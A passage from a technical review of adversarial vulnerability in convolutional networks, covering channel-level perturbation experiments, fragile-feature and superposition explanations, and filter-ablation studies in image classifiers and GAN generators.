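Coppola and Lee looked for kernel properties that might explain the ranking. They found a positive correlation between a channel's vulnerability rank and the L2 norm of its kernel, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. They attribute this to larger weights amplifying the adversarial noise more. They describe the correlation as strong, but call for more datasets and models to confirm it.

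The evidence is weaker than it looks in the plots. Each point is one channel at one set size, from 1 to 15, so a layer with 16 channels gives 240 points but has only 16 kernels. The ranking of channels barely changes with set size, and averaging over sets would produce some of that stability anyway. A correlation of 0.13 would be significant at the 0.05 level if there were 240 independent points, but with 16 it would have to reach about 0.50.

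Some link between norm and change is unavoidable in the first layer. Convolution is linear, so if the attack adds a pattern η to the image, the output of kernel *F*_j, before any nonlinear function, changes by

$$\Delta_j = F_j * \eta$$

where the star stands for convolution, and the bias cancels. If η were independent random noise with standard deviation *s*, the change at each position would have standard deviation *s* times the L2 norm of the kernel. For an attack that can shift each pixel value by at most ε, the largest possible change is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A first-layer kernel in ResNet-20 has 27 weights, nine for each of the three colours. If each has size 0.1, the norm is 0.52 and the largest change at a limit of 8/255 is about 0.085. Doubling the weights doubles both numbers.

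A larger change in a channel does not necessarily change the output more. In their standard forms, ResNet-20 and EfficientNetV2 follow the first convolution with batch normalisation, which divides each channel by its typical spread over the training images. Doubling a kernel also doubles that spread, so the later layers receive the same signal as before. After normalisation, the effect of the noise depends on its size relative to the channel's normal variation.

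Kernels with the same norm can differ a lot in this respect. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so suppose two of them each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The output of a kernel with weights 1 and 1 then has a standard deviation of 1.95, while the output of an edge detector with weights 1 and −1 has a standard deviation of 0.45. Random noise changes both outputs by the same amount on average, but after normalisation the change in the edge detector's output is more than four times as large. So in a network with batch normalisation, the correlation that Coppola and Lee found may come from something that tends to accompany a large norm, such as a particular kernel shape.

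Studies of adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked images as well as or instead of clean ones, also suggest that a kernel's size alone is a poor guide to vulnerability. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows that the first-layer kernels of such a network are smoother than those of an ordinary one, meaning that neighbouring weights are more similar. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compares networks trained to withstand increasingly strong attacks. In ResNet18, a measure of the largest kernels in the first two layers rose steadily with robustness, but in a wider network it did not. Because this result compares different networks, it doesn't contradict a link between norm and vulnerability within one network, but it is evidence against treating a large kernel as a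 weakness in itself.

### Size, sensitivity and direction

For a single channel, the first-order estimate of change times gradient is a product of three factors:

$$M(h)-M(h^{\{j\}})\;\approx\;\lVert\Delta_j\rVert\;\lVert G_j\rVert\;\cos\theta_j$$

Here Δ_j is the change in channel *j*, *G*_j is the gradient of the margin with respect to that channel, and θ_j is the angle between the change and the direction that lowers the margin fastest. A channel can rank high because the attack changes it a lot, because the later layers respond strongly to it, or because the angle θ_j is small.

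Coppola and Lee's ranking measures the product of how far a channel moves and how strongly the later layers respond to it, so a channel that moves far can outrank one that draws a stronger response. A high rank is good evidence that the attack can do damage through that channel, but much weaker evidence that the network relies on it for ordinary images.

The product of change and gradient is only an approximation, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. Even so, it predicts the effects of interventions better than the size of the change does. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images. Speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar, makes its reconstructions worse. They restored 64 of the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP block to their values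 on the clean image and measured how much of the lost quality came back. Choosing neurons by change times gradient recovered 44.7 percent. Choosing those that changed most recovered 29.1 percent, still more than the 0.2 to 5.1 percent recovered with random sets.

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts with typos and similar errors. Comparing whole layers in Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, they found that the layers whose activations changed most tended to be those where restoring clean activations repaired the fewest answers, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. The exact strength of each correlation is uncertain because neighbouring layers are so similar that the data amount to only three to five independent points.

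### What further experiments could separate

An obvious control for the 2024 experiment would be to change the same channel by the same total amount, but in a random direction. A first-layer channel of ResNet-20 has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, and in that many dimensions the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/32. By the formula above, random noise should therefore have only about 3 percent of the effect of a perfectly aimed change. The channel would be fragile to almost any disturbance if noise did nearly as much damage as the adversarial values, whereas almost no damage from noise would mean that the harm came from the pattern the attack wrote into the channel.

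Later studies show why such a baseline is useful. When Labiosa and colleagues patched random noise into the language model Qwen2.5-14B, 20.5 percent of the failed answers became correct, so some of the apparent repair from clean activations might also have happened with noise. Singh and Krishna used a stricter control, writing clean values from a different scene into the same 64 neurons and scaling them so that the MLP block's output changed by the same amount as with values from the correct scene. The correct values recovered 44.4 percent of the lost quality, while the wrong-scene values made the reconstruction worse by 20.2 percent of the original loss, so the benefit depended on the content of the values.

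Scaling every channel's adversarial change to the same length before the swap could also help separate the size of the change from the network's sensitivity to it. If the ranking stayed the same, it could not be explained by differences in how far the attack moves the channels. If the correlation with kernel norm disappeared, that would support the amplification account. Because of batch normalisation, the test would be worth repeating with each change measured relative to the channel's normal spread.

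Coppola and Lee do not report what happens when clean channels replace adversarial ones in an adversarial run, but they may already have the data. At a single layer with no shortcut around it, swapping 13 adversarial channels into a clean run gives the same mixture as restoring the other three in an adversarial run, and they tested sets of every size on both 16-channel networks. The published ResNet-20 results already show part of the effect. Most sets of seven Auto-PGD channels did serious damage, so restoring the other nine usually failed to undo the attack. With the Carlini and Wagner attack, losses above 90 percent required almost all of the channels, so restoring a few rescued more than a tenth of the images. For Imagenette, where they stopped at sets of four, the effect of restoring a few channels is unknown.

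This equivalence breaks down when information can bypass the layer. Singh and Krishna also used their radar model to classify land cover. Writing the noisy activations of the whole first MLP block into a clean run reproduced 100.4 percent of the loss caused by speckle, but writing the clean activations into a noisy run recovered only 21.9 percent. In a transformer, the block adds its output to a signal that bypasses it, so noise can reach later layers both through the block and around it. Applying Adversarial Intervention to one branch of a deeper ResNet block would therefore require both tests.

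Coppola and Lee examined only first layers, so their results do not show that shallow channels are more vulnerable than deep ones. They had hypothesized that certain shallow channels are among the leading causes of failure, since small changes can grow as they pass through a network. Swapping all the channels at any layer without a shortcut around it reproduces the full attack, so comparing layers would require measuring how few channels are enough, or how much of the damage is reproduced by swapping the same fraction of each layer's channels. The most vulnerable layer may also vary between models. Singh and Krishna found that restoration worked best in the first MLP block of their radar model but in the third block of a similar model trained on ordinary photographs.

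Each of the three datasets has only one trained network, so it is also unclear how much the results depend on the random starting weights. Channel 5 of one ResNet-20 need not correspond to channel 5 of another, so a repeat with different starting weights should compare quantities that do not depend on channel numbering, such as the loss from the worst triple, the share of triples that have little effect when perturbed, and the correlation with kernel norm.

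Perturbing channels in adversarially trained networks would show whether an uneven ranking is related to how easily a network is attacked. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes two robust digit classifiers that differ only in their starting weights. Both use only 3 of the 32 filters in their first layer, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer essentially produces three copies of the image with different brightness thresholds. Swapping these three channels would reproduce the whole effect of any attack, while swapping any of the other 29 would do nothing. The ranking would therefore be very uneven, yet these networks are much harder to fool than ordinary ones. An attack's effect may be concentrated in a few channels simply because the network uses few channels.

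The first layer is a sensible place to make this comparison. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared filters from 71 robust models with filters from ordinarily trained models of the same designs. The filters differed most in the deepest layers and the first layer. In the first layer, robust models consistently formed filters that can remove part of a perturbation. If Coppola and Lee's ranking reflects a weakness that training can correct, perturbing the worst triples should do much less damage in a robust network than in an ordinary one at the same attack strength.

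No published study appears to have repeated the experiment, with or without these controls. Coppola's (2023) master's thesis, *Investigating the causes of the vulnerability of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, explored the idea that some components are more vulnerable than others, but it is earlier work by the same researcher, not an independent check. The figures for one, three, four and seven channels all come from one paper and three trained networks.

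Coppola and Lee replace channel values with those from one particular attack, and a different attack might do more harm through the same channels. In the closest later work, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Hadad, Katz and Bassan look for a circuit, a subset of a network's filters that keeps the logits close to their original values when the remaining filters' values are replaced. They use verification software to check every combination of values that the remaining filters could take on a continuous region of images. If the check succeeds, no attack within that region can move the logits beyond a set tolerance by acting through the remaining filters alone.

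The usual methods find circuits by writing zeros or average values into the remaining filters. On CIFAR-10, only 46.4 percent of the circuits found with zeros and 33.3 percent of those found with averages passed the stricter check. Circuits that looked adequate under one replacement value often could not be guaranteed under others. The certified circuits were about the same size, but each took around an hour and a half to find, while the usual methods took a fraction of a second.

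## What the adversarial change in a channel consists of

Replacing a few channels' values in a clean run with their values from an adversarial run can make the network's answer wrong, as it did with three first-layer channels on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't show what the new values represent. They might be faint evidence for the wrong class, of a kind also found in ordinary images, or a mixture of unrelated signals that later layers misread. In the first case we would learn what the network uses on ordinary images, while in the second we would mostly learn how it packs its features together.

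### Units that attacks promote or suppress

An early approach was to identify what each channel detects and then observe how an attack changes the channel. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) did this for ResNet-152 in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, using a dataset that labels colours, materials, parts and objects pixel by pixel. They set a low threshold for counting a channel as a concept detector: its most active regions had to overlap with the concept's regions by more than 4 percent of their combined area.

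When an attack changed the network's prediction from "table lamp" to "studio couch", lamp detectors in the deepest layer became less active and sofa detectors became more active. In most comparisons, the channels whose active regions changed most matched human concepts better than random channels did, especially in deep layers.

A rise in sofa channels near the output is weak evidence that attacks work through nameable features. If the label changes to "studio couch", the last layers must contain something that favours that label, whatever went wrong earlier, so the rise fits almost any explanation. Xu and colleagues measured how much channels changed, and ran only one preliminary test of what those changes caused. In that test, masking sensitive channels tied to the wrong class improved robustness and slightly lowered accuracy on clean images.

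Yan and colleagues found that clean and attacked images activated channels much more similarly in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 than in an ordinary network. But of the 512 channels in the last layer before the logits, about 150 that lower the true class's score were still much more active on attacked images. They then trained a version with a mask that suppresses channels that lower the scores of the most likely classes. Accuracy under attack rose from 46.6 to 49.9 percent, and to 51.2 percent with a mask that also scaled the other channels by their relevance. This suggests that the overactive channels caused some of the remaining errors, but it doesn't test them directly, because training with the mask also changed what the channels represent.

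Neither study explains how a change too small to see can produce sofa signals in a picture of a lamp.

### Fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that such signals are common in ordinary images. Photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class, and training only for accuracy doesn't penalize a network for using them.

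Their definition uses two classes, with labels *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

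Suppose an attacker can shift any feature by 0.5. A feature with a correlation of 0.8 drops to 0.3 and still helps, but one with a correlation of 0.3 drops to −0.2 and points to the wrong class. The second feature is useful but fragile, or "non-robust" in the paper's terms. The definition doesn't require that a person could name the feature or that a single channel computes it.

To test whether attacks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues took a training image, for example of a dog, and picked another class, such as "cat". They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network labelled it "cat", and stored it under that label. They then trained a new network from scratch on a dataset made entirely of such images. The labels all looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did well on unaltered test images with correct labels.

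| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, although its numbers are lowest. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will mislabel ordinary dogs as cats. To get 43.7 percent right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10 percent, the network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary images. With random classes, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the attack strengthened.

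A second experiment removed fragile features instead. The researchers rebuilt each training image so that it matched the original only in the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. When they rebuilt the images using an ordinary network's features, the network trained on them had almost no robustness.

These experiments show that attacks can work through fragile features, but not that all attacks do. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new network cannot learn anything that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights.

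*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features respond to small parts of recognisable features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a vulnerable channel could carry a feature that people can name, but showing that it does would need separate evidence.

### Three features in two channels

Another explanation is superposition. A layer can represent more features than it has channels if each feature is a direction, meaning a particular combination of channel values, and the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable to attack as they represented more features per dimension, but left open how much this matters in practice.

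Let feature *i* have strength *a*_i and direction *v*_i, a vector of length 1. The channel values *h* are the sum of all *a*_i *v*_i, and a later layer can read feature *j* by projecting *h* onto its direction:

$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because few features are active on any ordinary image. An attacker can look for combinations of features that make it large.

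Suppose two channels must hold evidence for three classes, along the directions (0.8, 0.6) for cat, (−0.6, 0.8) for dog and (−1, 0) for truck. The network picks the class with the highest reading. An image with one unit of cat evidence sets the channels to 0.8 and 0.6. An attacker then adds 0.75 units of truck evidence, which lowers channel 1 by 0.75 and leaves channel 2 unchanged.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Cat reading | Dog reading | Truck reading |
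|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| Truck evidence added | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

The answer changes to "dog", although the image has no dog evidence and still has more cat evidence than truck evidence. Copying channel 1 into the clean run would reproduce the failure completely, so channel 1 is as vulnerable as a channel can be. Yet pushing it moves all three readings, so it isn't specifically a cat, dog or truck channel. If each feature had its own channel, the readings would be 1 for cat, 0 for dog and 0.75 for truck, and the answer would still be "cat".

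An attacker can raise dog above cat with a smaller total change than the truck-only attack requires. The most efficient attack changes each kind of evidence in proportion to the dot product of its direction with (dog − cat), which is −1 for cat, +1 for dog and +1.4 for truck. This attack removes cat evidence and adds real dog evidence, but about half of its effect on the margin comes from truck evidence. Fragile features and interference can therefore both contribute to the same attack.

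### Evidence for interference

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues studied toy networks much like this example in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first posted in October 2025). The inputs are amounts of evidence for several classes, the right answer is the class with the most evidence, and the network must pass all this evidence through a small number of channels. The right answer can always be computed from the inputs, so the researchers could exclude perturbations that change it.

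Gradient-based attacks closely followed the direction that the formula predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0 for random directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the margin, so a gradient-based attack should follow it whether or not the features overlap.

The success rates are more informative. When the network had as many channels as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two channels, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 percent for two classes to 11.1 percent for eight. With five channels, it fell from 92.0 percent for five classes to 33.5 percent for twenty. Mistakes that the network makes without an attack also lower these accuracy figures. At the same number of classes per channel, the wider network was usually more robust, so robustness also depends on capacity.

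An independent replication in 2026 found the same pattern. Over the same ranges, accuracy under attack fell from 100 to 18.7 percent with two channels and from 97.3 to 30.1 percent with five. The replication's longer training and stronger attack probably explain why the numbers differ. It also used a fairer baseline, random perturbations that happened to cause an error. These had a cosine similarity of 0.21 to 0.64 with the predicted direction, rather than 0. When features did not overlap, the attacks still followed the formula but rarely changed the answer. The replication covered only the toy networks.

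Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on ordinary image datasets, with a narrow layer just before the logits. Each class *c* has a direction *w*_c in this layer. For an attack that turns class *s* into class *t*, interference predicts that the logit of every other class will change in proportion to

$$r_c = w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$$

In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also pushed the logits of unrelated classes in the directions predicted from the network's weights, with horse going down and ship going up. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual pushes was 0.89 with two channels and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 channels and 0.34 with 100. Predicting these changes from the weights goes beyond the 2019 work on promotion and suppression, which described them after the attack.

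Part of the trend is probably unavoidable. With two channels, all ten logits depend on only two numbers, so any successful attack will move the other classes' logits in a fairly predictable way. A bigger problem for interference as a general explanation is that widening the layer from two channels to ten raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 57.6 to 89.1 percent, but accuracy under attack only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent. Stevinson and colleagues argue from this that narrow networks are not vulnerable merely because they are less capable. But it also means that reducing overlap in this layer gave almost no protection. The remaining vulnerability could still come from overlap in earlier layers, or from something else. The paper concludes only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

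In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. A multi-step attack raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351 in the last stage, but only from 36 to 40 in the first layer.

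An attack that exploits interference should activate many features at once, but an autoencoder might also need many directions to describe any activation unlike those it was trained on. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot vary superposition directly in a real network, so they can't measure how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, although it might be expected to if overlap between features makes networks vulnerable. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated how many channels each layer would need to hold its features without interference. Adversarial training lowered this number in narrow networks and on harder tasks, but raised it in wide networks and on easier tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell in early layers and rose sharply in deep ones.

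*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two explanations in a toy network that must reconstruct 100 inputs from 20 channels. Thirty of the inputs are strong, and the other 70 are weak and represent fragile features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak inputs, which left fewer features to overlap. So adversarial training might reduce superposition because it removes fragile features. But the strong inputs were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the network's error is squared, so ignoring a weak input adds only about 1/900 as much error as ignoring a strong one. Losing fragile features may hurt a real classifier much more.

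### What would tell the accounts apart

The two explanations make different predictions about a vulnerable channel, at least in their pure forms.

| | Fragile features | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| The adversarial change in the channel | Resembles how the channel responds to ordinary images of the wrong class | Combines features that rarely occur together |
| Scores of unrelated classes | No particular pattern | Move as the overlaps between directions predict |
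| A new network trained on the relabelled images | Learns to recognise the wrong class in ordinary images | Learns little that generalises |
| Reducing overlap without changing the layer's width | Has little effect on the harm | Reduces the harm |

A useful experiment would repeat the relabelling test for a single vulnerable channel. An experimenter could hold every other channel at its clean value while searching for a perturbation that causes an error through this one. She would then relabel the altered images with the wrong class and train a new network on them. If the new network recognised that class in ordinary photographs, the channel must have been carrying real evidence for it. With the truck-only attack from the example, the new network would learn to label traces of a truck as "dog", which would not help it recognise dogs.

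A positive result would not rule out interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the original relabelling experiment worked because attacks contain interfering combinations of useful signals. A new network might be able to learn from these if its features overlap in a similar way. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, strong correlations in the data forced separately trained networks into similar arrangements of features, and 98 percent of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5 percent when the inputs were uncorrelated.

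A more decisive experiment would change only the overlap and keep the task, the layer's width and the accuracy on clean images the same. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the strongest control so far instead widened the layer, which also gives the network more capacity. The survey describes it as an open question whether reducing overlap at a fixed capacity would make a network more robust.

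Coppola and Lee's results fit either explanation. Their vulnerable channels are in the first layer, while the best evidence for interference in image classifiers comes from the last layers. The relabelling experiment applies more directly because it tests what the perturbed images contain, regardless of where the network processes that content. Its result makes it plausible that some of what passes through the vulnerable channels is real evidence for the wrong class. But the experiment used whole images and other networks, so it can't show what any one channel carries.

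A vulnerable channel is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on a nameable feature. The adversarial values may carry a pattern that predicts the class but means nothing to a person, or they may disturb several features at once, as with channel 1 in the example. Even a label that fits channel 1's behaviour on trucks, such as "truck detector, inverted", would not explain why changing the channel changes the prediction from cat to dog. To show that the network relies on a nameable feature, an experiment would have to change only the network's representation of that feature, and overwriting a whole channel cannot do that when features share channels.

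## Removing filters from image networks, singly and in groups

Removing a filter, the set of kernel weights that produces one channel, has the same effect as ablating that channel. Engineers removed filters to make networks smaller and faster before anyone did so to study what the channels were for. By 2018, researchers knew of many channels that respond to nameable things such as beds or snow, and they began removing these channels to test whether networks depend on them more than on others.

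### Do selective channels matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They gave every channel (or neuron, in the digit network) a selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

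Here μ_max is the channel's average activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A channel that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one active only on dogs scores 1. They then set one channel at a time to zero and measured the increase in the network's test loss, a continuous measure of error.

A channel's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it did. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective channels did less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. On ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units might even be harmful. They noted, however, that they had measured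 selectivity for classes, not features.

The researchers also removed channels cumulatively, in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy after fewer removals than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, trained on correct labels, the five that generalised best withstood removal better than the five that generalised worst. How much a network depends on single channels therefore varies with training, even when the architecture is the same.

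In the CIFAR-10 networks, replacing a channel's activations with their average did more damage than replacing them with zero, although the average is usually recommended as the less disruptive choice. This is probably because a channel with a ReLU often outputs zero, so a constant moderate activation is more unusual for it than zero.

### The same removals, class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall performance does not show what single channels do. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, which has photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then removed one channel at a time and recorded accuracy separately for each class.

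One channel in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percent and on bedrooms by 15 percent. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percent. In the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 percent. Yet for more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percent.

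The two papers' results are compatible because overall accuracy averages over many classes. With 365 equally common classes, losing one completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Removing a channel that matters slightly to every class can lower it by more. Channels with a high selectivity index tend to matter to only one class, so overall accuracy understates their importance. Zhou and colleagues found that, within the same network, removing a more selective channel hurt overall accuracy less but hurt the worst-affected class more.

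Looking at the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat. Suppose removing a channel changed the result on 5 percent of images, as often for the better as for the worse. With 200 test images per class, the accuracy of a class would typically shift by 1.6 points, and the unluckiest class would lose nearly 5. Many of the reported losses are well above that. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the channels of a layer into random mixtures and removed one mixture at a time. The worst-class losses were smaller than for single channels. In these networks, then, single units mattered more to the computation than random mixtures did, a question that the 2013 comparison by Szegedy and colleagues had left open.

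The concepts a channel responded to also gave some indication of what the network used it for. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be harmed most by removing a channel, based on how well the channel's activity matched various concepts. On networks trained from different starting weights, the classifier was right for 38.7 percent of channels, compared with about 0.3 percent for random guessing among 365 classes.

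Later researchers still measure effects class by class but no longer assume that the channel is the right thing to remove. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any single number computed from the input, which includes directions in activation space and the features of sparse autoencoders.

### From single channels to groups

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) finds the evidence for concept channels unconvincing. It puts the average loss for a class at around 8 percent, with 50 percent as an extreme case, and predicts that removing all 37 aeroplane channels from a ResNet would barely affect its ability to detect aeroplanes.

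Removing a group of channels can reduce accuracy much more than removing a single channel. When Zhou and colleagues removed the channels whose loss hurt a class most, one after another, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 percent after five channels and more than 40 percent after ten. Removing random groups of the same size had almost no effect.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this work using VGG-16, another network trained on Places. They used training images to rank the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts. They then tested groups of channels on separate images, so a channel could not look important merely by chance. The test gives equal weight to ski resorts and all other scenes, so guessing scores 50 percent.

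| Channels removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four channels, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced ski resort accuracy to 64.0 percent. Across classes, removing each class's top 20 channels reduced average accuracy to 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. So a network can depend heavily on a small group of channels even if no single member seems vital. This doesn't quite refute the prediction about aeroplane channels, because Bau and colleagues chose the groups by their effect rather than by a shared label.

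They also found that channels important to many classes match human concepts better than channels important to one class or none. This is a good reason to take seriously the caveat about classes and features in the 2018 paper by Morcos and colleagues. Snow is useful for recognising ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so a channel that reliably detects snow need not be selective for any one of those classes.

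*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) describes a way to search for groups of channels directly. For one image, an optimiser adjusts a mask over the channels to find the smallest set that keeps a class's score at its original level. In one example, 25 of the 528 channels in a middle layer of GoogLeNet were enough. The other 503 may still matter, since some of them lower the score, and removing those can compensate for removing useful ones. The search also ignores the scores of other classes, so the gap between them and the chosen class could shrink even if the chosen class's score stays the same.

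Removing neurons in pairs shows more directly how single removals can mislead. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed neurons from a digit classifier with only 20 neurons in its first hidden layer. For one pair, more than half of the images of the digit 6 were misclassified only when both neurons were removed. They attribute this to redundancy, which is plausible, but two effects that add together can also push an image over the decision threshold. Some removals improved accuracy on particular digits. For example, removing one neuron lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

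They also showed that retraining can repair much of this kind of damage. In VGG-19, they repeatedly removed filters from one of the two most important layers and retrained the network after each round. With about 80 percent of the layer's filters gone, the retrained network's accuracy was within 4 percentage points of the original, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the top five. Removing filters without retraining therefore measures what a particular trained network uses, which may be far more than the task requires.

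### Doors on churches and doors in the sky

A generative adversarial network includes a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures, and a second network, which learns to tell these pictures from real photographs. The generator learns to make pictures that the second network classifies as real. Changing a channel in a generator changes the picture, so an experimenter can see the effect instead of inferring it from scores.

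Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generators trained on scenes such as churches and conference rooms. A separate model labelled the objects in each generated picture. For a set *U* of channels and a class of object *c*, they compared pictures with the set forced on and forced off:

$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\big]$$

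where *s*_c measures how much of the object is present at the altered locations. "Off" means zero, and "on" means the average activation that the channels have where the object appears. Since there are far too many sets of 20 among 512 channels to try them all, the researchers let each channel take a strength between 0 and 1, adjusted all the strengths together to increase the effect, and kept the 20 strongest.

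In conference rooms, turning off 20 channels removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which channels were chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. *GAN Dissection* suggests that the generator had learned that a conference room must have chairs. Redundancy could also explain the result, since in a dining room generator, 31 of the 512 channels in one layer matched tables or parts of tables. Removing 20 channels might leave enough to draw a table.

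The insertion experiment is harder to explain by the number of channels changed. The researchers forced on 20 channels that cause the church generator to draw doors, at a single position in the feature map. A door usually appeared if the picture had a window or a brick wall there, and its size, orientation and material suited the building. The same values produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

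The effect of the 20 door channels therefore depends on what the other channels contain at and around that location. The effect is large on walls and close to zero in the sky, so an average over all locations would make it look moderate. When the researchers followed the inserted values through the generator, the disturbance grew until layer 12 and affected the late layers more near buildings than near trees or sky. They could not explain how the later layers suppress the door. These layers may contain something like a rule about where doors belong, or they may respond weakly to a combination of door and sky that never occurred in training.

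In a network that generates images of churches, Bau and colleagues (2020) turned off the 20 channels that best matched trees. This removed 53.3 percent of the tree pixels, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. They take this as a sign that the generator had already computed what was behind the trees, though its later layers may instead have filled the gaps to match the surrounding building.

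Some channels only make a network's images worse, so a useful measure of importance has to allow negative values. Researchers in 2018 spent about ten minutes identifying 20 channels that were most active in images with visible flaws. Turning them off improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while turning off 20 random channels left it at 43.17.

### Sharing the cost between two backups

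Suppose two filters back each other up, as some attention heads in language models do. Performance is then an OR gate: it is 1 if at least one filter works and 0 if neither does. Removing both filters lowers performance from 1 to 0, but removing either one alone changes nothing, so tests that remove one filter at a time miss both.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members, solves this by averaging each filter's effect over every order of removal. If we remove filter A first, performance doesn't change, and removing B afterwards lowers it by 1. In the opposite order, removing A causes the drop of 1. Each filter's average is therefore one half.

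Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this idea to whole networks. By "neuron" they mean a filter. The value of filter *i* among *n* filters is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where *N* is the set of all filters and *V*(*S*) is the network's performance when only the filters in *S* work and all others are fixed at their average output. The difference in the numerator is the marginal contribution of filter *i*, meaning what it adds to *S*. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of that size, so every size gets equal weight. For the two backups, *V* is 0 for the empty set and 1 for every other set, and the formula gives

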